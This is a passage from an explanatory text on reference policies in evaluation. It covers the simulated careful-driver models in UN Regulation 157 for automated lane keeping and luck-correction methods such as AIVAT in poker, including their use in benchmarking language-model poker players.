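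A frozen reference avoids this, but it still becomes less useful with age. As systems improve, more of their differences are on tasks the old reference never solved, so it covers a smaller share of the relevant tasks. Its results can also become a outdated guide to which kinds of task are hard, as a trained predictor's can. The remedy is to add a newer frozen model, run it on every task, and recalculate all the scores. The new reference should not be an earlier version of a system being compared, such as the checkpoint in the Motif-2 recipe, because the two would probably share many weaknesses.

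## A reference driver in law: UN Regulation 157

Regulators can use a reference policy too. An automated lane keeping system drives a car along a motorway without input from the person behind the wheel. No such system can avoid every crash, because another car can swerve in too close, so a regulator has to decide which crashes to hold against it. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) forbids a system to cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It defines what is preventable by simulating a competent and careful human driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the system is expected to avoid the crash too; otherwise, the scenario counts as unpreventable.

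The Regulation took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. It applies the simulated driver to three scenarios. In a *cut-in*, a car from the next lane moves in front of the automated car. In a *cut-out*, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. In the third scenario, the car ahead suddenly brakes.

This reference policy is meant to be good at the task, unlike the random networks in the previous section. It has no randomness, so a single simulation gives its exact reference value, which is 1 if the driver avoids the crash and 0 otherwise. Under the Regulation, the simulated driver serves as guidance, and automated systems should avoid some crashes that a human could not. The Regulation also requires a system to avoid any collision it safely can.

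### The first driver model

The Regulation describes two driver models. The first can only brake, and in a cut-in it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car's sideways movement until the car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
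5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

In a cut-out, the model uses the same 0.375 metres and 0.4 seconds. When the car ahead brakes, the 0.4 seconds begin once that car's deceleration passes 5 m/s².

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). When the slower car is 22 metres ahead, it starts to move sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, and each starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane.

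The other car passes the 0.375-metre limit after 0.375 seconds, so the simulated driver starts braking after 0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.525 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by 15.25 metres, to 6.75 metres. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls from 10 to 7.7 m/s. At full braking, the simulated driver would need 7.7²/(2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 metres to match the other car's speed, but only 1.2 metres remain. It hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6.4 m/s (23 km/h), so the scenario is unpreventable. It would have needed a starting gap of at least 24.7 metres to avoid the crash.

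### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The first model either does nothing or brakes fully, whereas a careful human often eases off before a situation becomes an emergency. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a model that also eases off early. The UN added this model, the *Fuzzy Safety Model*, to the Regulation as the second driver model.

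This model first checks whether the two cars are on course to collide. In the example, the other car needs 1.7 seconds to close the 1.7-metre sideways gap, while the automated car needs 3.1 seconds to get completely past it, so they are on course to collide from the moment the other car starts to move across. The first model instead waits for the other car to leave its normal wandering zone.

The Fuzzy Safety Model then calculates two measures of danger, each from 0 to 1. The *proactive* measure, PFS, reflects whether the gap would be large enough if the other car braked hard. At these speeds it is 0 for gaps above about 110 metres and 1 for gaps below about 71 metres. The *critical* measure, CFS, assumes that the other car keeps its speed. For an automated car travelling at constant speed, with closing speed $v$, CFS is 0 at or above the first of these distances, 1 below the second, and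 changes linearly in between:

$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.75\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}, \qquad d_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.75\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}.$$

The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds, 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, and 6 m/s² is the hardest braking that the model uses. With $v = 10$ m/s, the two distances are 20 and 15.8 metres. The model's braking, in m/s², is

$$b = \begin{cases} 4 \times \text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0,\\ 4 + 2 \times \text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0. \end{cases}$$

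At the starting gap of 22 metres, PFS is 1 and CFS is 0, so the model sets the deceleration at 4 m/s². When the reaction time ends, 0.75 seconds later, the gap is 14.5 metres and CFS has reached 1, which raises the deceleration to 6 m/s². At that rate, the model needs about 10.7 metres to match the other car's speed, so it avoids the crash. It can't brake as hard as the first model, but it starts braking 0.775 seconds earlier.

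The main text of the Regulation has a third standard for cut-ins, and the pass and fail criteria for track tests come from the main text. It requires a system to avoid the crash if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision exceeds $v/(2 \times 6) + 0.35$ seconds. Both conditions apply at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The three standards draw the line at different starting gaps in the example:

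| Standard | Smallest starting gap at which the crash counts as avoidable |
|---|---|
| First driver model | 24.7 m |
| Formula in the main text | 23.3 m |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 18.2 m |

At 22 metres, only the Fuzzy Safety Model classifies the crash as one the system should have avoided. Mattas and colleagues likewise found that anticipation plays a large part in reducing the number of unpreventable scenarios. They also compared four driver models with real traffic data and judged their own the most suitable.

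### Thirty-eight near-crashes

That comparison used everyday motorway driving, which contains few emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both of the Regulation's models on dangerous cut-ins. The data came from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual routes in six regions of the United States for up to three years. The researchers reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which an undistracted driver had braked to avoid a car cutting in.

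For each near-crash, they found the moment when the human driver began to brake and removed the braking, so the car continued at constant speed. They then put each driver model in control in turn. The other car always followed its recorded path, so any difference in the result came from the driver model's braking. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash, so only those 24 could test whether a model can prevent one.

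| | First driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |

The first model typically braked half a second later than the human driver. Its three crashes all involved a car moving sideways relatively fast. The model takes the same time to react however abruptly the other car moves, whereas people tend to react faster in more urgent situations. The Fuzzy Safety Model typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human driver, and in five events it braked more than two seconds earlier. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

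The first model therefore wrongly classes at least three events as unpreventable, although ordinary volunteers avoided all three crashes. A system that crashed in these events would still match the reference driver. The true error rate is uncertain, since three crashes in 24 usable events are compatible with a rate anywhere from 3% to 32%.

The Fuzzy Safety Model could have the opposite fault. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly towards the automated car, stays in its lane for a second or two, and then suddenly cuts in. The model may already have slowed down because of the drift, which a competent human driver would reasonably have ignored. The model would then class the crash as preventable although such a driver could not have prevented it.

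The near-crashes cannot show how often the model succeeds where competent humans fail, because every human driver in the sample avoided a crash. Finding such cases would require real crashes, which Olleja and colleagues recommend including in future tests. The selection may also exaggerate how early the model brakes compared with human drivers. SHRP2 identified dangerous events partly from signs such as strong braking, so a driver who noticed the other car early and slowed gently might never have entered the sample.

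Each model applies the same standard to every system, so its errors matter less for comparing two systems than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. If the boundary has to be wrong, a regulator concerned with safety has good reason to prefer that it be too strict. But the Regulation's standard is supposed to be a human one, and no one has yet shown that either model provides it.

### From two classes to several grades

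A reference value that is always 0 or 1 cannot rank preventable scenarios, so the Regulation also suggests ways to grade test difficulty. With the first model, a scenario is "difficult" if braking below 5 m/s² would not prevent the crash, and "unavoidable" if even 7.6 m/s² would not. This grading cannot rank scenarios in which the car ahead brakes. None of them is graded difficult or unavoidable, because the Regulation's simulations start with a two-second following gap and the first model then avoids every crash.

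With the Fuzzy Safety Model, a cut-in is easy if PFS is at most 0.85, difficult if CFS is at least 0.9, and medium in between. The braking formula gives a deceleration of up to 3.4 m/s² in easy cut-ins and at least 5.8 m/s² in difficult ones. The 22-metre example is difficult. In the other two scenarios, "difficult" starts at a CFS of 0.5, or 5 m/s². Evaluators should compare grades only within one type of scenario, because the same label stands for different amounts of braking in different types.

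Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran a test campaign to see whether the Fuzzy Safety Model could grade the difficulty of preventable cut-ins in practice. They concluded that the tests were feasible and the grading was effective, and they suggest using the model beyond the Regulation to cover varied traffic with a limited number of tests. Several of them had helped to develop the model, so an independent trial would be valuable. It would need to show that higher-graded cut-ins are also harder for systems with different designs, since the grades directly measure only how hard the model has to brake.

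### Beyond the three scenarios

The driver models cover only three kinds of event, and they never steer. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, propose a method for any type of scenario and any set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. They first use traffic data to estimate how often a type of scenario occurs and how its details vary. A regulator then sets a rate $\epsilon$, in events per hour, below which an event is too rare to count as foreseeable. The foreseeable range of speeds, distances and other details satisfies

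$$E[n] \times \big(1 - P(\text{details within the range})\big) = \epsilon,$$

where $E[n]$ is the expected number of such scenarios per hour. If a car meets five cut-ins per hour and the regulator sets $\epsilon$ at one event per 10,000 hours, the range has to include all but one in 50,000 cut-ins.

Their method also replaces the yes-or-no judgement of whether a crash is preventable with a crash probability between 0 and 1. They estimate this probability for each scenario by simulating a driver whose behaviour varies from run to run. A regulator can require systems to avoid crashes that the simulated driver avoids in, say, 95% of runs. The probability serves as a reference value and can rank scenarios that the Regulation's models put in the same class. Because the estimates contain sampling noise, de Gelder and Op den Camp include a way to decide when they have run enough simulations.

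The result still depends on the choice of driver model and on the description of the scenario. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) simulated 362 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways, each at ten different following gaps. The first model crashed in 538 of the 3,620 simulations, the Fuzzy Safety Model in 387, a driver based on the main text's formula in 349, and a fourth model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 266. All four are meant to represent a skilled and attentive driver, but the first crashed about twice as often as the fourth.

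They then replaced each recorded movement with a few numbers, as the Regulation does, and repeated the simulations. When the car ahead braked, the simplified simulations often missed a crash or other failure that had occurred with the recorded movement. Adding the other car's average acceleration made the simplified cut-ins more accurate. An anchor can therefore be wrong even with a perfect driver model, if the description of the initial state omits something that makes the task hard.

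### Where the starting line is drawn

All of these methods start the simulation shortly before the emergency. By then, the automated car has already set its speed and its distance from the car ahead, and both affect how dangerous the emergency is. The state at the start of a cut-in on a real road is therefore partly a result of the system's earlier driving.

Suppose system C leaves a long gap to the car ahead and system D follows closely. Because C leaves more room, other cars start cutting in when they are 30 metres ahead of it, compared with 22 metres for D. The speeds are the same as in the earlier example. Each system meets 100 cut-ins, and C crashes in 2 of them while D crashes in 50.

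The first driver model needs a gap of 24.7 metres to avoid a crash, so it classes all of C's cut-ins as preventable and all of D's as unpreventable. C's two crashes therefore count against C, while D's 50 are excused. C's adjusted score is −2 points, because it avoids 98% of crashes where the reference avoids all of them. D avoids 50% where the reference avoids none, so it scores +50, higher than C even though D is far more dangerous. This is the same error as grading support tickets by the customer's final mood, because the gap, like the mood, is an affected feature.

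In an official track test, the approval authority chooses the test conditions. If it gives C and D the same speed and the same gap, the comparison is fair but measures only how well they handle an emergency. C gets no credit for the emergencies that its longer gap would have made milder.

The Regulation covers caution in separate requirements. A system must anticipate danger, and at 60 km/h a car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the car ahead. Above that speed, national rules apply. These requirements set a minimum, so a system gets no extra credit for leaving three seconds instead of 1.6.

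The difference can decide whether a crash happens. If the car ahead instantly starts braking at 1 g from 60 km/h, the first driver model needs a gap of about 28 metres to stop in time. It avoids a crash at the two-second gap used in the Regulation's simulations (33.3 metres), but not at the legal minimum (26.7 metres). The Regulation's main text nevertheless requires an automated system following at the minimum distance to avoid a crash when the car ahead brakes fully.

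An evaluator could give credit for caution by starting the simulation earlier, for example a minute before the cut-in, with every system at the same speed and position. The reference driver and the evaluated system would then each set their own following gap. But this approach has several drawbacks.

First, the reference driver would have to drive normally as well as react to emergencies. Olleja and colleagues point out that the Regulation's models were not designed for normal driving. A Fuzzy Safety Model that brakes whenever a neighbouring car drifts might be a poor guide to how a careful person drives for a whole minute.

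Other traffic would also have to react to the system. Olleja and colleagues could replay the other car's recorded path because their simulations covered only a few seconds. In a minute-long simulation, a system that slowed down might lead the other driver to cut in earlier, or not at all. The evaluator would need a model of the surrounding drivers, and any errors in it would affect the results.

Finally, if the simulation started earlier, most runs would contain no emergency. De Gelder and Op den Camp had to search 109,986 recorded vehicle trajectories to find 362 cut-ins by slower cars at short distances, about one for every 304 trajectories, and none of the recordings contained even a near-crash. Whether a cut-in happened would become part of the result instead of part of the task, so the evaluator would need far more runs to measure the same difference between two systems.

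A compromise that takes less work is to start a few seconds earlier and script the other car's movement relative to the road or the car ahead, instead of relative to the automated car. A system that had left more room would then face an easier cut-in and crash less often, while the reference value would stay the same for every system. This approach would still miss effects on other drivers' decisions. For example, a longer gap may lead to more cut-ins, and only an evaluation that counts crashes per kilometre would include that effect.

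### Reference drivers in later UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In July the UN sent member countries the text of a new Regulation, which will apply in those that neither object nor opt out (United Nations, 2026). A system must still match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026).

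However, manufacturers now have to show this through a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed guidance in May under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the human standard. They could use either a reference driver or rules about behaviour. Another version of the guidance listed there adds that no single approach is presumed better.

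That flexibility makes sense for systems that drive in cities, where three motorway scenarios cover little of the driving, but it also lets manufacturers choose their own reference driver. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. A system's driving does not affect such a model, but its manufacturer can choose a model that is easy to beat. If two manufacturers use different reference drivers, their results cannot show which system is safer unless someone tests both systems against the same one.

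## Correcting for luck with values fixed before play: poker

An automated car on a real road helps create the situation in which another car cuts in front of it. A poker player also shapes what comes later, because the betting so far determines how much money is at stake when the next card arrives. But no player can influence which card arrives, and everyone knows the probability of each card. An evaluator can therefore calculate how lucky a card was, even in the middle of a hand, and correct the result for it. The difficulty anchor is then a *value function*, chosen in advance, that estimates how good every possible position in the game is, rather than a measurement of the initial state.

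Most of this research uses Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear in three stages (three cards, then one, then one), with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player can match the current bet, raise it, or *fold* (give up the hand). If at least two players remain at the end, the best five-card hand wins the pot. Researchers often measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

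Luck can hide large differences in skill. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and beat it by more than 90 mbb, a margin that professionals consider huge. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) point out in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Single hands can be even more misleading. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) describe a hand in which Alice has a pair of jacks and Bob has a six and a five. Two more sixes appear among the first three shared cards, and Bob wins a large pot. Zinkevich and colleagues judge that Alice outplayed him, because she bet well before the unlucky cards came and lost less afterwards than a typical player would have.

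### Dealing the same cards twice

The oldest way to correct for luck comes from bridge tournaments, where several pairs of players play the same deals. In the poker version, called *duplicate*, the deck is stored so that two programs can play each deal twice, swapping cards the second time. Neither can do better overall just by getting better cards.

Duplicate is awkward with people because they remember the cards. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) describes matches in which two professionals played opposite sides of the same deals against one program, so the result measures the pair rather than either person. Larger tables make the logistics worse, since a full duplicate match with six players needs 720 arrangements of the players for every deal. The International Federation of Poker used only six, and its organisers still had to prepare 432 decks for 72 hands. When someone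 turned over one card too early, the organisers had to discard that hand at all six tables.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a simpler method. They have a fixed computer player play against itself with the cards from each real hand, and use its result to judge how good those cards were. The computer player is a reference policy, and its result is a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the one being measured.

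Let $X$ be the evaluated player's result on a hand and $Y$ the reference player's result with the same cards. The corrected result is

$$Z = X - c\,\big(Y - E[Y]\big).$$

The term in brackets averages zero, so $Z$ has the same average as $X$ for any fixed number $c$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - 2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) + c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best choice, $c^* = \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. The remaining variance is then $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and 0.9 removes 81%.

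The method requires knowing $E[Y]$, which is zero here because one player's gain is another's loss and the reference player is equally likely to get any seat. Davidson and colleagues estimate $c$ from the same hands they correct, which adds a bias that vanishes as the number of hands grows.

In three-player games from a 2011 computer poker competition, the control variate reduced the standard error for all nine programs, by 22% to 50%, while duplicate increased it for five of them. Duplicate did somewhat better in two-player no-limit games. The control variate can also assess people individually. In one 1,000-hand match against a program, the human team lost 779 mbb. One of its two members roughly broke even, and the other lost about 1,600 mbb.

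### Correcting one card at a time

The reference player's result describes the whole deal, but the importance of a card depends on how the hand has gone. An ace matters little to a player who has already folded. An *advantage sum*, which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced, therefore makes a separate correction each time a card arrives:

$$\hat u = u + \sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{e} k(e \mid h_t)\,V(h_t e) - V(h_t e_t)\Big).$$

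Here $u$ is the player's actual result and $h_t$ is the history of the hand just before chance event $t$, including all the bets so far. The event that occurred is $e_t$, and $k(e \mid h_t)$ is the known probability of each possible event $e$. The value function $V$ estimates the player's final result from any history. Each term in brackets is the average value of the possible cards minus the value of the card dealt, so a lucky card lowers the corrected result and an unlucky one raises it.

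The player's earlier bets affect $h_t$, so the history is an affected feature, but this does no harm because the same history appears in both parts of the subtraction. The correction compares different cards in the same situation and gives the player no credit or blame for having reached it. It can also remove noise that arises after a task starts, which an anchor on the initial state cannot.

Zinkevich and colleagues took their value function from DIVAT, a tool for assessing decisions in two-player limit poker, where the rules fix the size of each bet. DIVAT includes a policy, written by an expert, that bets according to the strength of a hand. The value of a history is the average result if both players follow this policy from that point on. In effect, the evaluator calculates a reference value at every stage of the hand, including the beginning. Over 70,000 hands that a program played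 against itself, correcting for luck with these values reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand. Without the correction, an evaluator would need 5.7 times as many hands for the same precision.

Designing DIVAT's policy took a lot of expert knowledge, and the policy works for only one kind of poker. A successor, MIVAT, learns its value function from recorded hands. Davidson and colleagues report that MIVAT reduced variance about as much as DIVAT in two-player limit poker and also worked for no-limit and six-player games.

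### Why a wrong value function does no harm

The corrected result has the right average whatever value function the evaluator uses, provided that it is fixed beforehand. To see why, consider the moment just before a card arrives. The history $h_t$ can no longer change, so $V(h_t e)$ is a fixed number for each possible card $e$. Card $e$ arrives with probability $k(e \mid h_t)$, so the average of $V(h_t e_t)$ is

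$$\sum_e k(e \mid h_t)\,V(h_t e).$$

This equals the first part of the term in brackets, so the term averages zero. The players' decisions affect which histories occur, but the average correction is zero in every history, so the sum of the corrections also averages zero.

In a small example game, a player gets a high card or a low card with equal probability and then chooses whether to play or fold. Playing wins 2 chips with a high card and loses 2 with a low card, while folding loses 1. A careful player who folds every low card averages 0.5 chips per hand, while a careless player who never folds averages 0.

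A sensible value function gives a high card the value 2 and a low card the value −1, which average 0.5. The evaluator then subtracts 1.5 from the result after a high card and adds 1.5 after a low one. A badly wrong value function gives a high card −4 and a low card 6, which average 1, so the evaluator adds 5 after a high card and subtracts 5 after a low one.

| Player | Value function | Result with a high card | Result with a low card | Average | Variance |
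|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Careful | Sensible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful | Wrong | 7 | −6 | 0.5 | 42.25 |
| Careless | None | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Careless | Sensible | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careless | Wrong | 7 | −7 | 0 | 49 |

A bad value function makes the results less precise but does not bias them. The wrong value function makes the careful player's results about 19 times as variable, but both averages stay the same, so the gap between the players is still half a chip.

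The adjusted scores in earlier sections lack this protection, so an outdated reference policy can favour one system when two systems get different tasks. Poker evaluators avoid this because they know the probability of every card and can add back the average value of all the cards that might have come. A support desk could do something similar if it assigned tickets to agents at random from a known mix. The evaluator would subtract the reference value of each ticket and add back the average reference value of the mix. A poor reference policy would then add noise without favouring either agent.

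The value function can come from the evaluated system itself. When Burch and colleagues assessed the poker program DeepStack, they used DeepStack's own value estimates. These estimates cannot raise or lower DeepStack's average score, whereas defining difficulty by DeepStack's success rate would erase the difference being measured.

### What AIVAT adds

Luck in poker comes from the players' random choices as well as the cards. Good players act unpredictably, for example by bluffing with a certain weak hand one time in four, and the result can depend on whether they happened to bluff. Burch and colleagues' tool, AIVAT, also corrects for these choices when the evaluator knows a player's strategy.

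The correction works as it does for cards. Suppose the value function assigns the player's position 2 after a bluff and −2 after a fold. If the player has a one-in-four chance of bluffing, the average value is −1. The evaluator subtracts 3 if the player bluffs and adds 1 if the player folds, and these corrections average zero.

AIVAT also uses private cards that the known player could have held but didn't. The opponent cannot see those cards, so would have acted in the same way as long as the known player made the same bets. The evaluator can therefore replace the actual result with an average over all the possible private hands:

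$$\frac{\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,u(z')}{\sum_{z'} \pi(z')}.$$

Each $z'$ is a version of the hand in which the betting and the opponent's cards are the same but the known player's cards may differ. Its result is $u(z')$, and $\pi(z')$ is the probability that the deal and the known player's strategy would produce it. Suppose the player called the last bet with a pair of tens and lost 20 chips, but would have won 20 with a pair of aces. If these are the only two possibilities and the betting makes aces twice as likely as tens, the average is (2 × 20 − 20)/3, a gain of about 6.7 chips. AIVAT calculates its corrections using the same kind of average.

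Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT on Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker used in research. When both players followed the strategy behind the value function, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 3.5 chips to 2.3, while AIVAT, using only one player's strategy, reduced it to 0.006. That was close to the best possible case. When the opponent called or raised at random, the value function was less accurate, and AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.8 chips to 1.4.

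Burch and colleagues then applied AIVAT to DeepStack's 2016 match against 33 professionals. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 492 mbb per hand, with a 95% confidence interval of ±220. The AIVAT estimate was 486 ± 40. They report an 85% reduction in standard deviation, which would give the same precision with 44 times fewer hands, although the two intervals imply a factor closer to 30. The benefit was clearest for individual opponents. Against Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack lost 87 ± 753 mbb per hand, an interval too wide to show which player was better, while the AIVAT estimate was a win of 411 ± 138.

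The value function can be very simple. DeepStack also played 28 matches that lasted until one player had no chips left, and won 14 of them. The plain estimate of its chance of winning a match was 0.5 ± 0.2. With each player's share of the chips as the value, the AIVAT estimate was 0.59 ± 0.018.

### Choosing the values after seeing the cards

The proof requires the value function to be fixed before the cards arrive. Suppose the careful player in the small game plays four hands and gets three high cards and one low card. The uncorrected average is 1.25 chips. Let $g$ be the value of a high card minus the value of a low one. The evaluator subtracts $g/2$ after each high card and adds $g/2$ after the low one, so the corrected average is

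$$1.25 - \frac{g}{4}.$$

An evaluator who chooses $g$ before the deal does not know whether it will raise or lower the result, and its effects cancel over many sets of four hands. After seeing the cards, the evaluator could choose $g$ to produce any average. For example, $g = -15$ gives the player an average win of 5 chips per hand, and $g = 25$ gives the same player an average loss of 5.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed how far this can go with real data. They used 10,000 published hands between professionals and Pluribus, a program that beat them at six-player poker in 2019. They gave the value function a separate adjustable number for every history used in the corrections, and fitted those numbers to make each player's corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus,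 then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb, with standard errors between 25 and 113. Poker players consider even 100 mbb immense, and the players cannot all have won, because each player's winnings came from the others' losses.

A full hand of poker rarely repeats exactly, so a value function this flexible can give nearly every hand its own correction. These corrections can move all the results close to one number, and the small spread then makes that number look precise.

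In a second experiment, Kim and Sandholm fitted the value function to the t-statistic, which is a player's average divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about −2 usually count as statistically significant. After ten rounds of fitting, one value function showed Pluribus winning with a t-statistic of 93, and another showed it losing with a t-statistic of −95. The researchers also produced both a winning and a losing result for every other player, and the least extreme of the 28 results had a p-value below 10⁻⁶².

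They conclude that an evaluator must fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published study that broke this rule, and they stress that the original finding about Pluribus was correct. The rule also matters for other difficulty anchors. An evaluator who tries five reference policies after seeing the results, and reports the one that most favours a particular system, makes the same mistake with fewer adjustable numbers.

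### A 43% saving and its possible bias

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands whose corrected results are more uncertain, to get more from an imperfect value function. Some of the function's estimates are more reliable than others, for example because the training data contained many similar positions. The researchers used a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each value, and from this they calculated the uncertainty of each hand's corrected result. To keep a hand from influencing its own correction, they divided the data into ten parts and corrected each part with a model trained on the other nine.

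Without correction, the standard error of Pluribus's win rate was 88 mbb. Correcting with the value function and equal weights raised it to 99 mbb, and using the weighting with the same value function lowered it to 75 mbb. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard error, so the weighting reduces the number of hands by about 27% compared with no correction and by 43% compared with equal weights.

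Weighting can also bias the result. Suppose an agent wins an average of 100 mbb in small pots and loses 100 in large pots, and that the two are equally common. Its true average is zero. If the model is less certain about large pots and gives them a third of the weight, the weighted average is +50. In general, with $w$ as the weight of a hand and $\hat v$ as its corrected result, the bias in a large sample is

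$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, \hat v)}{E[w]}.$$

Kim and Sandholm estimate a bias of 3 mbb for their main model. For two other models, the estimate is 80 mbb, which is larger than the standard error of 74. Weighting with either of these two models changed Pluribus's win rate from −80 to about zero. None of the three models should produce any bias if its assumptions hold, so the 80 mbb estimate suggests that the assumptions of those two models fail on this data. An evaluator who uses such weights should also publish the equally weighted result, since a large gap between the two results may indicate bias.

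### Stopping once the result is clear

Every hand a language model plays costs money. The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), a public service, pits models against a superhuman poker program and corrects the results with AIVAT. Playing 5,000 hands cost about 3 US dollars with GPT-5.4 Nano, but 1,915 dollars and 636 hours with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent to test a system that gives language models expert advice relevant to each decision. This cost about 7 to 30 cents per hand, or 350 to 1,500 dollars for the minimum of 5,000 hands. According to Provost and colleagues, AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands, so without it each *PokerSkill* evaluation would have cost 3,500 to 15,000 dollars.

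Stopping as soon as the result is clear would save more, but ordinary confidence intervals don't allow it because they are valid only for a number of hands chosen in advance. An evaluator who checks after every hand has many chances to mistake luck for a real difference. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated 2,000 evaluations in which the true average was zero. They checked a 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped when it first excluded zero. Within 5,000 hands, 61% of the evaluations had wrongly shown a difference, half of them by hand 59.

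A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each hand, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, so the evaluator can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. AV-AIVAT combines a confidence sequence with AIVAT's corrections.

Li, Chen and Huang tested AIVAT on 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language models using PokerSkill. It reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. They also counted the hands needed for the interval to narrow to ±1 big blind per hand, using two kinds of confidence sequence. With the first, which is only approximately valid, raw results took 74 times as many hands as corrected results. With the second, which has an exact guarantee when its conditions hold, they took only 1.37 times as many.

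The difference arises because the stricter sequence has to allow for the largest result that any single hand could produce. If no result can exceed $B$ in either direction, the half-width after $t$ hands is at least

$$\frac{4B\ln(2/\alpha)}{t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. Both players start each hand with 200 big blinds, so Li, Chen and Huang set $B = 200$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the half-width is at least $2{,}951/t$. The interval cannot narrow to ±1 big blind in fewer than 2,951 hands, even if every corrected result is identical. Raw results take only a little longer than that, which leaves AIVAT little to save.

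Neither figure reliably shows how much an evaluator would save. The approximate sequence should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of evaluations, but in resampling tests on the corrected results it did so in an average of 12.4%. The stricter sequence almost never raised one, but its guarantee requires a proven limit on the corrected results, and the corrections can push those results beyond the money at stake. Li, Chen and Huang proved such a limit for Leduc hold'em but not for the full game, so they treat the figure of 1.37 as descriptive.

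The target of ±1 big blind per hand is also too coarse to detect the improvement from the PokerSkill advice. One big blind is 1,000 mbb, and the advice improved GPT-5.5's result by 75 mbb per hand, from −132 to −57. To reach ±50 mbb, the stricter sequence would need at least 59,000 hands, which would cost about $4,100 to $17,700 at PokerSkill's prices.

AV-AIVAT also refines the rule about fixing values in advance. The values must be fixed before the data they adjust, but other data can already have come in. The evaluator can train the value function for hand $t$ on hands 1 to $t-1$, but never on hand $t$ itself. That function is fixed before hand $t$ starts, so the proof still applies. Once the hand is over, the evaluator can use its data to improve the values for hand $t+1$.

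In simulations of Leduc hold'em, Li, Chen and Huang started with a wrong model of the opponent and used past hands to update it. Updating closed 77% to 79% of the gap in variance between the original values and ideal ones. In one set of simulations, with the updated values, it took a median of 2,280 hands to reach a precision of ±0.1 chips, compared with 3,078 for the original values and 1,786 for the ideal ones.

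Unlike a change of reference policy, these updates don't require the evaluator to recalculate earlier scores, because the corrections average zero before and after every update.

### Where nobody knows the probabilities

These corrections cover only events whose probabilities the evaluator knows just before they happen. That always includes the cards dealt, but it includes a player's choices only if the evaluator has that player's strategy. People cannot state the exact probability with which they would have bluffed, and the evaluator cannot learn it from a language model that returns only an action. In the GTO Wizard evaluations, the evaluator has only the opponent's strategy, so luck in the evaluated player's choices stays in the results, adding noise but no bias.

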